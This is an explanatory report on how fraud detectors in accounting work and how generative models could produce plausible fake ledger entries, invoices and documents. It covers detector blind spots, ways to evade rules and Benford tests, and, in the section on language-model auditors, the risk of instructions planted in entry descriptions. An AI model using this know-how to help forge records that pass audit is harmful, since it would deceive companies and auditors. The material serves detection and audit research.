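# Fraud and anomaly detectors against AI-generated invoices, ledger entries and documents

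## Ledgers, invoices and the attacker's position

Fraud detection in accounting means picking out the few financial records that somebody ought to examine. Companies do it to stop false payments before the money leaves, and outside auditors to check that the published accounts are sound. Both rely on software, from simple rules (such as flagging every entry made after midnight) to models that learn what a company's records normally look like.

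A forger also needs to know what a normal record looks like. Generative models, which produce new text, images or table rows, learn this from examples. How much this helps the forger depends on which records they can write and which ones other people hold.

### One purchase, from order to payment

*3.5 Use Journal Entries to Record Transactions and Post to T-Accounts*, a section of an OpenStax accounting textbook, gives the example of a small printing company, Printing Plus, that buys equipment for $3,500 on 5 January and pays for it on 18 January.

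The company records each of these events as a journal entry, which lists amounts against named accounts in two columns, debit on the left and credit on the right. The two columns must add up to the same total. A debit raises asset accounts, such as cash and equipment, and lowers accounts for debts the company owes. A credit does the opposite. On 5 January, Printing Plus debits Equipment by $3,500 and credits Accounts Payable, the account for money owed to suppliers, by the same amount. On 18 January, it debits Accounts Payable by $3,500, which clears the debt, and credits Cash by the same amount. The general ledger is the full set of such entries, and accountants build the financial statements from it.

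In a larger company those two entries come at the end of a trail of documents from several departments. McGraw Hill's *Auditing the Purchasing Process*, a chapter of an auditing textbook, describes the trail at a clothing company called EarthWear. With the Printing Plus figures put in, it looks like this:

| Step | Record | Who creates it | Journal entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Purchase requisition | Staff who need the goods | None |
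| Order | Purchase order, with a copy to the supplier | Purchasing department | None |
| Delivery | Receiving report | Receiving department | None |
| Bill | Invoice | Supplier | Debit Equipment $3,500, credit Accounts Payable $3,500 |
| Payment | Electronic transfer or cheque | Accounts payable department, with the cashier's department mailing any cheques | Debit Accounts Payable $3,500, credit Cash $3,500 |

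The accounts payable department compares the receiving report with the purchase order and the invoice before it enters the bill. The supplier wrote only one of the five records, the invoice. The company wrote the rest, and its bank keeps a separate record of the payment.

Most of this does not appear in the ledger. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the business software SAP stores a journal entry. One table holds the entry's number, type, date, time and currency, and another holds its lines, each with an account, a debit or credit mark and an amount. A detector that works on the ledger can check these fields but not the equipment.

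One company's entries for one year came to 307,457 lines in that study. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev, 2026) used the ledgers of four audit clients, which ran from 3,461 to 279,975 lines. An audit team can read only a few of these lines closely.

### Detectors and generators

An anomaly detector is a rule, statistic or model that scores how unusual a record is compared with the others. It needs no examples of fraud. The auditor gets a ranked list and works down from the top.

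A supervised detector trains on past records labelled fraudulent or legitimate, then scores new records by their likeness to the known frauds. Such labels hardly exist for ledgers because, as Gronewald and colleagues note, genuine misstatements are rare and almost nobody labels them. They therefore call the unsupervised anomaly detector the natural tool. Labels are easier to find elsewhere in finance. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests fraud and credit-risk models on four public datasets that cover card payments, online transactions and loans.

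A generative model learns patterns from examples and produces new examples that resemble them. A tabular generator produces table rows, such as ledger entries. A language model can produce the wording of an invoice, and an image model can produce a picture of a receipt.

Detectors and generators can use similar neural networks. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks* (2017), Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues looked for odd journal entries using an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. Two years later, several of the same researchers used a variant of that network to produce fake entries.

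### Unusual, machine-made, fraudulent

A record can be unusual, machine-made or fraudulent without being either of the other two, though people easily infer one from another.

Many unusual records are honest. Schreyer and colleagues (2017) observe that auditors' standard tests for rare values produce many false alarms, because reversals, provisions and year-end adjustments look odd but carry little fraud risk. The auditors and forensic accountants they consulted added that an entry with a rare value is more often an error than a fraud. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international auditing standard on fraud, the difference between the two is intent, which ledgers do not record. The standard defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to gain an unjust or illegal advantage.

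Fraudulent entries can also look ordinary. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* (2026), which tests detectors on a synthetic ledger, lists among its limitations that fraudsters often design entries to resemble regular bookings. This may take little effort. On 10 January, Printing Plus does $5,500 of work for a customer who will pay later, so it debits Accounts Receivable and credits Service Revenue. A manager who invented both the customer and the job could post exactly the same entry, with the usual accounts, a plausible amount and equal debits and credits. The difference would appear on 23 January, when the real customer pays, because no cash would arrive from an invented one.

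EarthWear orders from and pays many of its suppliers through a system in which computers exchange the documents. Nobody considers these machine-made orders suspicious. Forgery, meanwhile, does not require AI. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated. The fraudster created false physical documents in 39% of these cases and altered real ones in 33%.

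A tool that finds traces of an image model in a receipt shows only that a machine made the picture. Authenticity is closer to what an auditor wants to know. The IAASB defines it by whether the named source produced the document and had the authority to do so, and whether anyone has tampered with it since. By that definition, an invoice that a supplier's own chatbot drafted is authentic, while one that a thief typed by hand in the supplier's name is not. Authenticity still doesn't show that the charge is valid, since a genuine supplier can send a genuine invoice for goods it never delivered.

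### Three attackers

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. With financial records, capability depends largely on which fields and systems the attacker can write to. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a borrower who can choose the loan amount and the income to declare but cannot edit the credit bureau's file. The forged record must also be feasible, meaning that it obeys the format, arithmetic and business rules of the system it enters. If a journal entry's debits and credits don't match, the software will reject it before any detector runs.

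Three people with very different reach come up again and again.

**The employee with an expense claim** can read the expense policy, their own past claims and the decisions on them. They write the claim form and supply the receipt, but have no access to the merchant's till records or the card issuer's data. They can try repeatedly, perhaps every month, and pass off a rejected claim as a mistake, so they can learn what gets through. The company knows the money goes to the employee's own bank account, but is deceived about what it was for. ACFE distinguishes personal spending described as business, inflated amounts, invented expenses and expenses claimed more than once. Such schemes appeared in 13% of its cases, with a median loss of $36,000, and typically ran for 18 months before anyone found them.

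**The outsider with an invoice** may be a real supplier or a complete stranger. The supplier knows its own orders, prices and past invoices, while the stranger has only what is public or stolen. Either can write an invoice and the emails around it, but normally not the purchase order, the receiving report or the company's list of approved suppliers. An outsider can try many companies and see which ones pay, but learns only whether each invoice was paid, and a refused invoice may alert the company. However good the document looks, the money reaches the outsider only if the details of a bank account they control get into the company's payment system.

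The ACFE data covers people who defraud their own employer, so it is hard to use it to estimate fraud by outsiders. In its billing schemes (21% of cases, median loss $90,000), insiders get the employer to pay improper bills, for instance through a shell company. These insiders use the kind of invoice an outsider would, but they also know how the company approves payments.

**A manager with ledger access** can read the whole ledger, including past years, and can write entries or tell someone else to. The IAASB considers auditors more likely to miss fraud by management than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate the records or override the controls that would stop others.

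In a 2019 paper, Schreyer and colleagues describe how such a manager might use a generative model. The manager trains it on the company's past entries, then posts generated entries that replace the suspicious ones or surround them with similar entries. The auditors later receive an extract containing these entries. The researchers assume that the attacker has no access to the internal workings of the auditors' tests. A manager could still privately test entries against their own detectors as often as they liked, but would get few attempts at the real audit.

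A manager who falsifies the accounts may profit without making a false payment. The IAASB's examples include managers who inflate earnings to obtain a bank loan or increase their own pay. But the manager does not write the bank's records or the customers' books. The generated entries also have to add up, since auditors usually reconcile the extract with the published accounts. Financial statement fraud makes up only 6% of the ACFE cases, but its median loss is $1 million.

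Attackers in these positions can also work together. A supplier with a friend in the receiving department can get a false receiving report to go with a false invoice, and the IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive to an auditor. Median losses in the ACFE cases were $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more, although this may be because bigger schemes need more people.

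### Measuring a detector when fraud is rare

Suppose a ledger has 100,000 entries, of which 50 are fraudulent. A detector flags 45 of the 50, so its recall, the share of fraudulent entries it flags, is 90%. It also flags 1% of the legitimate entries, which is its false positive rate.

Both figures sound good. But there are 99,950 legitimate entries, and 1% of them is about 1,000. The auditor therefore receives about 1,045 alerts, of which 45 are real. Precision, the share of flagged records that are fraudulent, is 45 / 1,045, or 4.3%. In general, with p for the share of fraud in the ledger, r for recall and f for the false positive rate:

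precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is tiny, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. In the example, cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% increases precision to about 31%, while raising recall from 90% to 100% increases it only to 4.8%.

Accuracy, the share of records that the detector classifies correctly, is nearly useless here. The detector above is about 99.0% accurate, but a program that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate.

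Most detectors give each record a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a record is flagged. Two common measures don't depend on that choice. ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random fraudulent record above a random legitimate one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. PR-AUC, often computed as average precision, summarises precision across all levels of recall. Guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.0005 in the example.

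Unlike ROC-AUC, PR-AUC depends on how rare fraud is, which is why Zeng and colleagues use it as their main measure. If the example detector gives only a yes or no, and ties count as half, its ROC-AUC is 0.945. That figure would stay the same if the ledger held 5,000 frauds instead of 50, but precision would rise from 4.3% to about 83%. Fraud makes up 0.17% of the records in Zeng and colleagues' card-payment dataset and 3.5% in their online-transaction dataset. The 0.05% in the example is only an illustration, and the true rate in company ledgers is hard to estimate with so few labels.

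Auditors are also limited by their review budget, the number of flagged records that people have time to examine. If the budget is 100 entries, the relevant measure is precision among the 100 highest-ranked alerts. In the example, a detector that ranked its alerts well could put most of the 45 frauds in that group, while one that ranked them at random would put about four there.

Even a high share of anomalies at the top of the list can be misleading. Gronewald and colleagues planted five types of anomaly in a real ledger of about 280,000 lines, and three of their detectors each placed an average of 98 anomalies in the top 100. On average, at least 95.8 of those were of one type, postings to an account that the company had never used before. An auditor reviewing the top 100 would have seen almost no anomalies of the other four types.

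## What anomaly detectors look for in a ledger

Three detectors filled an auditor's list with never-used accounts because of how they calculate their scores. Every detector measures how unusual an entry is by a particular quantity, such as a frequency or a distance, so a fraudulent entry scores high only if it is unusual by that measure.

Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Accounting Anomalies in the Latent Space*, distinguish two kinds of anomaly in journal entries. A global anomaly has a rare value in a single field, such as an account the company hardly ever uses. A local anomaly combines common values in a rare way, for instance when someone in purchasing posts to a payroll account. They consider local anomalies harder to find and more likely to be fraud, since people who commit fraud try to imitate regular activity. A relational anomaly is even harder to find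 because it appears only when someone compares several records. For example, if a payment settles the wrong invoice, both records may look normal.

### Rules for known warning signs

The simplest detectors are rules, which auditors also call red-flag tests. Auditing standards require tests of journal entries, and auditors mostly rely on rules to choose which ones to read. A rule takes one or two fields of an entry and returns yes or no. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* applies four of them to the synthetic ledger of a company that trades in garden tools. They flag:

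- the 1,000 largest entries
- cash payments above €1,500
- entries that someone made ten or more days after the date on the document
- entries from weekends or from outside the hours of 8 a.m. to 5 p.m.

The ledger has 51,076 entries, including 573 planted anomalies. The rules caught all 573 because the researchers had planted them only among entries that the rules flag. The rules also flagged 10,019 normal entries, so about 95% of the alerts were false.

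Rules cover only the frauds that somebody has thought of, and anyone who knows their thresholds can use them to avoid being flagged. For example, the last three rules would not flag a cash payment of €1,490 entered promptly on a Tuesday morning. The first rule would not flag it either if at least 1,000 other entries are larger.

### Benford's law

In many collections of amounts, far more begin with 1 than with 9. Benford's law gives the share of amounts whose first digit is d:

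P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1% of amounts begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The law works best for amounts that vary widely, from small to very large. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) studies customs declarations and suggests applying the law only to traders with many transactions and at least one type of goods for every five transactions. A company that sells three products at fixed prices would deviate from the law even without fraud.

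An auditor can test a set of amounts with a chi-square statistic. For each of the nine digits, the auditor squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, then divides the result by the expected count. The statistic is the sum of these nine values.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 payments, of which 950 follow Benford's law. A manager invented the other 50, all between €4,000 and €4,999 to stay below the €5,000 approval limit.

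| First digit | Expected | Observed | Contribution to chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301.0 | 286 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 176.1 | 167 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 124.9 | 119 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 142 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 75 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 66.9 | 64 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 58.0 | 55 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 49 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 45.8 | 43 | 0.2 |

The total is about 23.2. When amounts follow the law, the total exceeds 15.51 only 5% of the time and 20.09 only 1% of the time, according to the critical values in *Benford's law first significant digit and distribution distances* (2017). The auditor therefore has good reason to look at the 142 payments that begin with 4, but the test can't identify which 50 of them are false.

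The result also depends heavily on the number of records. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, calculated that one would expect a significant result at the 5% level once non-conforming records made up 13.23% of a set of 1,000, 4.28% of 10,000 or 0.43% of a million. These records had evenly spread first digits, which distort the totals less than many records starting with 4 would. A good deal of fabrication can therefore go unnoticed in a small set, while a trivial and innocent departure is enough to make a very large one fail. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) ran the first-digit chi-square test on six real data sets, including the expenses of the state of Oklahoma, and all six failed.

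A manager who knows Benford's law can invent amounts that follow it. If the first digits of the 50 invented payments had matched the expected proportions, the statistic in the example would be close to zero. Barabesi and colleagues designed tests for this situation that also use later digits. They tried the tests on traders in an EU country whose declared values fit the law by first digit, and the tests marked those traders as highly suspicious. The researchers recommend closer checks in such cases but do not treat the result as proof of fabrication. Digit tests examine only the amounts, not who posted an entry, to which account or when.

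### Rarity, one field at a time

A detector can take all the fields into account by measuring how rare each value is and adding up the results. In its basic form, the score of a record x is

score(x) = Σⱼ log(1 / pⱼ(xⱼ))

where pⱼ(xⱼ) is the estimated probability of the record's value in field j. The Histogram-Based Outlier Score (HBOS) divides each field's values into bins and uses the share of records in each bin. ECOD, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ECOD*, introduced, uses tail probabilities instead, meaning the share of records with a value at least as extreme. Both are fast and easy to explain to an auditor, since each field's part of the score is visible.

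HBOS and ECOD detect global anomalies but largely miss local ones, because they add up a separate score for each field. Suppose a user makes 2% of all entries and an account appears in 1% of them. An entry by that user to that account scores log 50 + log 100, or about 8.5 with natural logarithms. The score is the same whether the user posts to that account every week or has never done so before.

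### Isolation, distance and reconstruction

Other detectors consider the fields together. An **isolation forest** chooses a field at random, cuts the records in two at a random value, and repeats this until each record is on its own. Unusual records tend to end up alone after few cuts. The forest repeats the process with many random trees and computes

s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c)

where h(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate the record and c is the number to be expected in a sample of that size. Scores near 1 mean quick isolation. A fraudulent entry in the middle of a crowd of similar entries takes many cuts, so its score is low.

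On the garden-tool ledger, an isolation forest found 554 of the 573 anomalies, with 5,546 false alarms. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* then combines the forest with the rules in two ways. Keeping only the entries that both flagged left the same 554 anomalies and cut the false alarms to 1,214. When the rules' results were added as extra input fields, the forest found all 573 anomalies with 1,881 false alarms, far fewer than the 10,019 from the rules alone. But every anomaly was of a kind that the rules flag, so the extra fields were a strong indicator of these anomalies. They would give no such indication of a fraud that breaks no rule.

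A **nearest-neighbour detector** treats each record as a point in space, with one dimension for each field, and measures the distance to, say, the fifth-closest other record. An enormous payment is far from all other records, and an odd combination of accounts often is too, because the distance covers all the fields at once. The local outlier factor, a related method, compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its neighbours.

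This kind of score fails when a posting is repeated often enough. Gronewald and colleagues noticed that client ledgers contain many exact duplicates, and in one ledger 912 postings belonged to groups of six or more identical rows. Each of those postings is at distance zero from its fifth-nearest neighbour. If someone entered six identical fraudulent postings, each would also get the lowest possible score.

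The score from an **autoencoder** measures how badly it rebuilds a record after compressing it into a few numbers. If xⱼ is one of the k values that describe the record and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value, the reconstruction error is

E(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)²

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each record into a code of a few numbers, then rebuilds the record from that code. The code has room only for common patterns, so the network tends to rebuild a rare combination of field values as a more common one, which produces a large error. Principal component analysis (PCA) works similarly but uses weighted sums of the fields instead of a neural network. A variational autoencoder compresses each record into a range of likely codes rather than a single one.

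Schreyer and colleagues planted 95 anomalies in a company's real ledger and used an autoencoder to score the entries, mainly by reconstruction error. In one setup, regular entries scored 0.045 on average, local anomalies 0.248 and global ones 0.295, though the anomaly scores varied widely between training runs. An autoencoder can therefore detect local anomalies, but it can also learn a fraudulent pattern that recurs often enough.

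The cut-off also limits how many anomalies a detector can find. *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data* flags the 1% of entries with the largest reconstruction errors, or 511 entries. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have missed 62 of the ledger's 573 anomalies, and the autoencoder found 138.

### Models trained on labels

Gradient-boosted trees are the usual choice when a company has labels. The program builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting some of the errors of those before it, and the finished model gives every record a probability of fraud. Unlike the detectors above, it can learn which rare accounts are harmless. However, it has little basis for detecting a fraud that resembles none of the labelled ones.

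### Language models that read entries

*AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether each ledger entry is anomalous. The model receives the date, user, accounts, amounts, tax rate and description, and returns a verdict with a short explanation. It needs no training on the company's data. The researchers tested several models on 5,000 entries from the garden-tool data, 50 of them anomalous.

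| Method | Anomalies found (of 50) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 50 | 942 | 5% |
| Isolation forest | 50 | 169 | 23% |
| Mistral Small 22B | 49 | 711 | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 466 | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 50 | 68 | 42% |
| Mistral 8B | 48 | 12 | 80% |

These precision figures are calculated from the counts. The paper gives 53% for the rules and 90% for Mistral 8B, apparently because it averages the results for anomalous and normal entries.

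Mistral 8B did very well, but the larger Mistral model produced about 60 times as many false alarms, so it is hard to say that language models in general are good at this. All of these models are small or dated by late-2026 standards. Kadir and colleagues preferred models with downloadable weights because accounting data is confidential.

Another test used 5,000 transactions from a real ledger. The model's instructions included statistics about the whole ledger and the isolation forest's output for each transaction. Gemma 7B found 256 of 329 anomalies with 32 false alarms. Without the isolation forest's output, it raised 1,973 false alarms, but the counts for that run add up to 5,300 transactions rather than 5,000, so the comparison is rough. The real ledger had no labels, so the researchers used rules to decide which transactions were anomalous. The test therefore measures how well a model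 reproduces those rules and gives little evidence of whether it can detect fraud that they miss.

Language models can flag an entry whose description doesn't fit its account, a mismatch most other detectors ignore. Relying on the description also makes them vulnerable, because whoever posts the entry writes it. One risk Kadir and colleagues list is that someone could put instructions to the model in that field.

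### Nine detectors, one review budget

Gronewald and colleagues compared most of these families on the same ledgers. They ranked the records with nine unsupervised detectors, using settings fixed beforehand, and examined what an auditor who could review only a limited number of records would find at the top. They also trained gradient-boosted trees on the labels to see which anomalies could be detected at all from single records.

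The four client ledgers came from DATEV, a German company that supplied them in anonymised form. A budget of 100 postings (single lines of a ledger) covers 2.9% of the smallest and 0.04% of the largest. In the main experiment, the researchers altered 1.5% of the postings in each ledger, in one of five ways:

- an extreme amount
- an extreme payment period
- an account that the company had never used
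- a contra account (the account on the other side of the entry) that the company had never used
- two familiar accounts that never otherwise appear together

All the other fields kept their real values. The researchers also used a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, 850 of which its generator had marked as anomalous. The misses reported below occurred even though nobody designed the anomalies in either kind of ledger to get past the detectors.

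| Detector | Anomalies in first 100 postings, largest client ledger | Anomalies in first 1,000 entries, public ledger | Rank of first cross-linked clearing, public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBOS | 4 | 67 | 703 |
| ECOD | 5 | 83 | 1,103 |
| Isolation forest | 11 | 67 | 774 |
| Local outlier factor | 11 | 74 | 6,895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 34 | 215 | 4,641 |
| PCA | 98 | 101 | 5,529 |
| Autoencoder | 98 | 111 | 6,493 |
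| Variational autoencoder | 98 | 100 | 6,933 |
| Autoencoder with learned account codes | 27 | 154 | 5,198 |
| Gradient-boosted trees (given the labels) | 99 | 672 | 4,900 |

The three scores of 98 come almost entirely from never-used accounts. This is because the encoding gave each account its own column, with a 1 if the posting used the account and a 0 otherwise. A never-used account therefore produced a column with a single 1, which fit no common pattern, so the reconstruction error was huge.

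There were too many contra accounts to give each its own column, so only the 20 most frequent got one, and the rest were represented only by how often they occur. Nearly all the detectors failed with this encoding. No detector's first 100 postings included more than 15% of the never-used contra accounts on any client ledger. The two irregularities are much alike to an auditor, but the choice of encoding made one obvious and hid the other.

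Nearest neighbours found only 34 anomalies on the largest ledger, but they were of at least two types. To reward variety, Gronewald and colleagues counted at most 20 hits in the list for each of the five types. On this measure, which runs from 0 to 1, nearest neighbours scored at least 0.284 and the three leaders at most 0.226. On the smallest ledger the order was reversed. Nearest neighbours had one more hit than the variational autoencoder but missed most of the never-used accounts, while the autoencoder found them all. The best detector therefore depends on the company and on which risks the auditor cares about.

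Nearest neighbours also did worse when the anomalies were milder. In a test with 3% anomalies on a ledger of 17,505 postings, the 100 postings it ranked highest included 83 anomalies when the extreme amounts and payment periods were five times the ledger's 99.9th percentile. The number fell to 47 when they were equal to that percentile, which is still an unusual value. A forger who chose a typical amount would produce a much less extreme entry than either version of the test.

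### Ordinary entries that don't fit together

The public ledger is a two-year version of the garden-tool company's. It comes from the first author's research group and contains eight kinds of anomaly. For HBOS, ECOD, PCA and the two plain autoencoders, 96 to 99 of the 100 top-ranked entries were legitimate postings to rarely used accounts, such as those for wages and rent. An auditor who checked only the top 100 from one of these detectors would have found at most four anomalies.

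One kind of anomaly was the cross-linked clearing. A clearing is an entry that settles an earlier one, as a payment settles an invoice. Each of the 20 cross-linked clearings was ordinary when viewed alone, but its reference pointed to an unrelated transaction with a different amount.

Nearest neighbours, the unsupervised detector with the most hits in the first 1,000 entries, found its first cross-linked clearing at rank 4,641. In a randomly ordered list, the first of 20 such entries would appear at about rank 4,900 on average. Gradient-boosted trees also averaged 4,900, even though they had the labels. HBOS found its first cross-linked clearing at rank 703 and ECOD at 1,103, and both had found all eight kinds of anomaly by rank 1,386. A random list would have about a one-in-eight chance of including a cross-linked clearing by rank 703, so these earlier finds may be partly luck.

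Two other kinds, certain delayed entries and weekend postings, were almost as hard to find. None of the nine detectors had more than 5% of either kind, or of the cross-linked clearings, in its first 1,000 entries. Labels helped with the delayed and weekend entries but not with the clearings. Much of the evidence was in the relation between entries. Depending on the kind of anomaly, a different user had booked the original invoice in 74% to 100% of the anomalous clearings, compared with 1% of the normal ones. (The 1% is a convention of the generator, as many real companies want different people to book and to pay.)

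Gronewald and colleagues then counted the fields in which each clearing differed from the entry it settled. Ranking by that count put all 20 cross-linked clearings in the first 1,000 entries. They devised this check after seeing what the detectors had missed, so the result doesn't show how well such comparisons would work on new frauds. The ledger did contain the information needed to flag these clearings, but detectors that score one row at a time couldn't use it.

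Every detector has blind spots even before an attacker adapts to it or alters a record until it passes. Some are specific to one method or encoding, and an auditor might cover those by running several detectors, though Gronewald and colleagues did not test combinations. The most widespread blind spot is the entry that looks ordinary and is wrong only in relation to another entry. Adding a second row-by-row detector would do little to catch such entries.

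All three attackers can benefit. The manager's invented sale at Printing Plus is an entry of this kind. An outsider's false invoice, once the company accepts it, enters the ledger as a regular purchase that the usual clerk booked during working hours. An employee's false expense claim may look like any other travel expense. These last two entries look normal because an honest colleague made them.

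### Learning from the auditor's reviews

A detector could learn from the auditor, who finds out during the audit which flagged entries are anomalous. Gronewald and colleagues simulated this with DeepSAD, a neural network that places normal records near a central point and known anomalies far from it. The simulated auditor reviewed the top 25 entries, the network retrained on the answers, and the cycle repeated until the auditor had reviewed 100 entries.

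On the public ledger, the number of anomalies found in 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3 when the network used the auditor's answers, averaged over three runs. The number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight. Without those answers, the same procedure found 40.3 anomalies of 3.3 kinds, so the answers increased the number of anomalies found but not the number of kinds.

The labels came from the top of the detector's own list, so they mostly taught it to find more of what it was already finding. In one run, 60 of the 71 hits were postings to the same unauthorised bank account. None of the 300 entries reviewed with feedback over the three runs on the public ledger was a suspicious cash payment, a weekend posting, a cross-linked clearing or one of the hard-to-find delayed entries. The detector also got more hits on the client ledgers after feedback, but the researchers did not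 record their types.

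## How generative models produce plausible ledger entries

A network that scores how normal a ledger entry looks has learned much of what is needed to generate a normal-looking one. Researchers mostly build tabular generators for legitimate purposes. Sattarov, Schreyer and Borth (2023), for example, developed *FinDiff* to let central banks share realistic financial data without revealing confidential records. But a fraudster could train the same kind of generator to produce fake entries.

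Realistic ledger entries are hard to generate because their fields depend on one another. If a generator drew each field separately, picking each value as often as it occurs in the ledger, each column would look right on its own. But the resulting ledger would be full of local anomalies, such as purchasing clerks posting wages or rent payments carrying the tax code for printer ink. A useful generator has to learn which values go together. For some purposes, it also has to get sums right, keep dates in order and connect each payment to the invoice it settles.

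### Adversarial networks and variational autoencoders

CTGAN is a generative adversarial network for tables, with two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator estimates whether a row is real or generated. During training, the discriminator gets better at telling real rows from generated ones, while the generator is adjusted to make the discriminator wrong more often. TVAE, from the same paper, is a variational autoencoder that produces new rows by decoding random codes.

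Both reproduce common categories fairly well but tend to break strict rules. Long, Xu and Brintrup (2025) explain in *LLM-TabLogic* that training against a discriminator captures broad patterns but does not enforce rules such as "if the city is London, the country is the UK".

Generative models can also get amounts wrong. *Hierarchical Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2026) compares the mean of each numeric column in real and generated tables. On a table of German credit data, the means were off by an average of 869 for CTGAN and 622 for TVAE, but only 10 for a baseline that treats the columns as independent. Columns with large values dominate these averages. In a wholly generated ledger, such errors would distort the account totals. They would matter less to a manager who wants only a few entries and can check the amounts by eye.

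### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a real row x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises, so noise gradually replaces the row. The network takes xₜ and t as input and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate a row, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of several hundred steps.

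Diffusion models learn by adding noise to data and removing it. This suits amounts, but an account number is only a label, so there is no sensible way to add a little noise to it. *TabDDPM* (Kotelnikov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2023) adapted diffusion to tables that contain both amounts and labels. It gives every category its own column of zeros and ones, which gets unwieldy when there are thousands of suppliers or accounts. FinDiff instead represents each category as a point on a plane. It adds noise to the point's coordinates, removes the noise, and picks the category nearest the result.

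Sattarov and colleagues tested FinDiff on 100,000 payments by the City of Philadelphia, which are about as close to a company's payment records as public data gets. Each payment had seven categorical fields and an amount. In the table, a score of 1 means a perfect match with the real data.

| Generator | Single columns | Pairs of columns |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.782 | 0.576 |
| TVAE | 0.791 | 0.634 |
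| TabDDPM | 0.900 | 0.535 |
| FinDiff | 0.901 | 0.838 |

TabDDPM did as well as FinDiff on single columns but worst of all the models on pairs of columns. Its payments contained the right values in about the right proportions, but often in the wrong combinations. FinDiff was much better at combinations, and less than 1% of its payments were copies of real ones. However, the researchers tuned FinDiff's network separately for each dataset, which may account for some of its lead.

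FinDiff did less well on very uneven amounts. On a table of investment fund holdings, where a few values are enormous, it scored 0.534 for single columns with ordinary scaling and 0.764 with a quantile transformation, which replaces each amount with its rank. Ledger amounts are often uneven in the same way.

Newer diffusion models have outperformed FinDiff. *Constrained Tabular Diffusion for Finance* (Cardei, Munoz and colleagues, 2026) compared five generators on a dataset of nearly three million consumer loans with 41 columns. On pairs of columns, CTGAN scored 0.800, TVAE 0.872 and FinDiff 0.948. TabSyn, which compresses the rows before applying diffusion, and TabDiff, which learns a separate noise schedule for each column, both scored about 0.965. A classifier could still pick out their rows better than by guessing.

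Other work gives users more control over the output. The survey *Diffusion Models in Finance* (2026) describes one successor to FinDiff that constrains rows to be plausible for a particular financial entity, and another that generates records of a rare class on request. People usually want rare records to train fraud detectors.

### Language models that write rows as text

A language model can treat a row as a sentence, such as "account is 6100, cost centre is Berlin, amount is 412.50". GReaT, a 2022 method, fine-tunes a language model on a table written this way and then uses it to generate new rows. The model predicts each piece of text from the pieces before it, and it has usually written the city before it predicts the country. This helps keep related fields consistent.

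Long and colleagues list several drawbacks of GReaT. It generates data slowly, the order of the fields affects the quality, and it has difficulty with precise numbers because it builds them from fragments of text. It can also invent values that never occurred in the data. In a ledger, that could mean an account that doesn't exist, which the accounting software would reject. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so GReaT's mistakes are a poor guide to those a current model would make.

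### Rules within a row

*Evaluating Inter-Column Logical Relationships in Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Long, Xu and Brintrup, 2025) tested how often generated rows obey the rules that real ones follow, using order data from an international online retailer. Each generative method produced about 140,000 rows. One score measures whether hierarchies hold, such as city, state and country, or product, category and department. Another measures whether orders come before their deliveries and whether quantity times unit price equals the total.

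| Method | Single columns | Hierarchies | Dates and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 90% | 39% | 39% |
| TabDDPM | 33% | 16% | 59% |
| TabSyn | 96% | 72% | 68% |
| GReaT | 90% | 98% | 97% |
| SMOTE | 98% | 98% | 87% |

CTGAN and GReaT reproduced single columns equally well, but CTGAN's entries broke most of the rules and GReaT's broke hardly any. TabDDPM seems to have failed altogether on this dataset. Its row is not a fair test of diffusion models, because all the models ran with default settings and TabDDPM's results also vary greatly between datasets in the FinDiff paper.

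SMOTE, a method from the early 2000s, makes a new row by blending two similar real ones, without using a neural network. The new row keeps most of the relationships between fields in the original rows, and SMOTE came close to GReaT or beat it on every column of the table. Someone who already has the ledger may therefore get most of what a generator offers by copying real entries and changing them slightly.

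An attacker can easily discard rows that break a rule, or repair them with ordinary software, for example by recalculating a total. Cardei and colleagues instead enforce the rules during generation. After each denoising step, their method moves every number to the nearest permitted value, sets the probability of forbidden categories to zero, and scales up the probabilities of the others.

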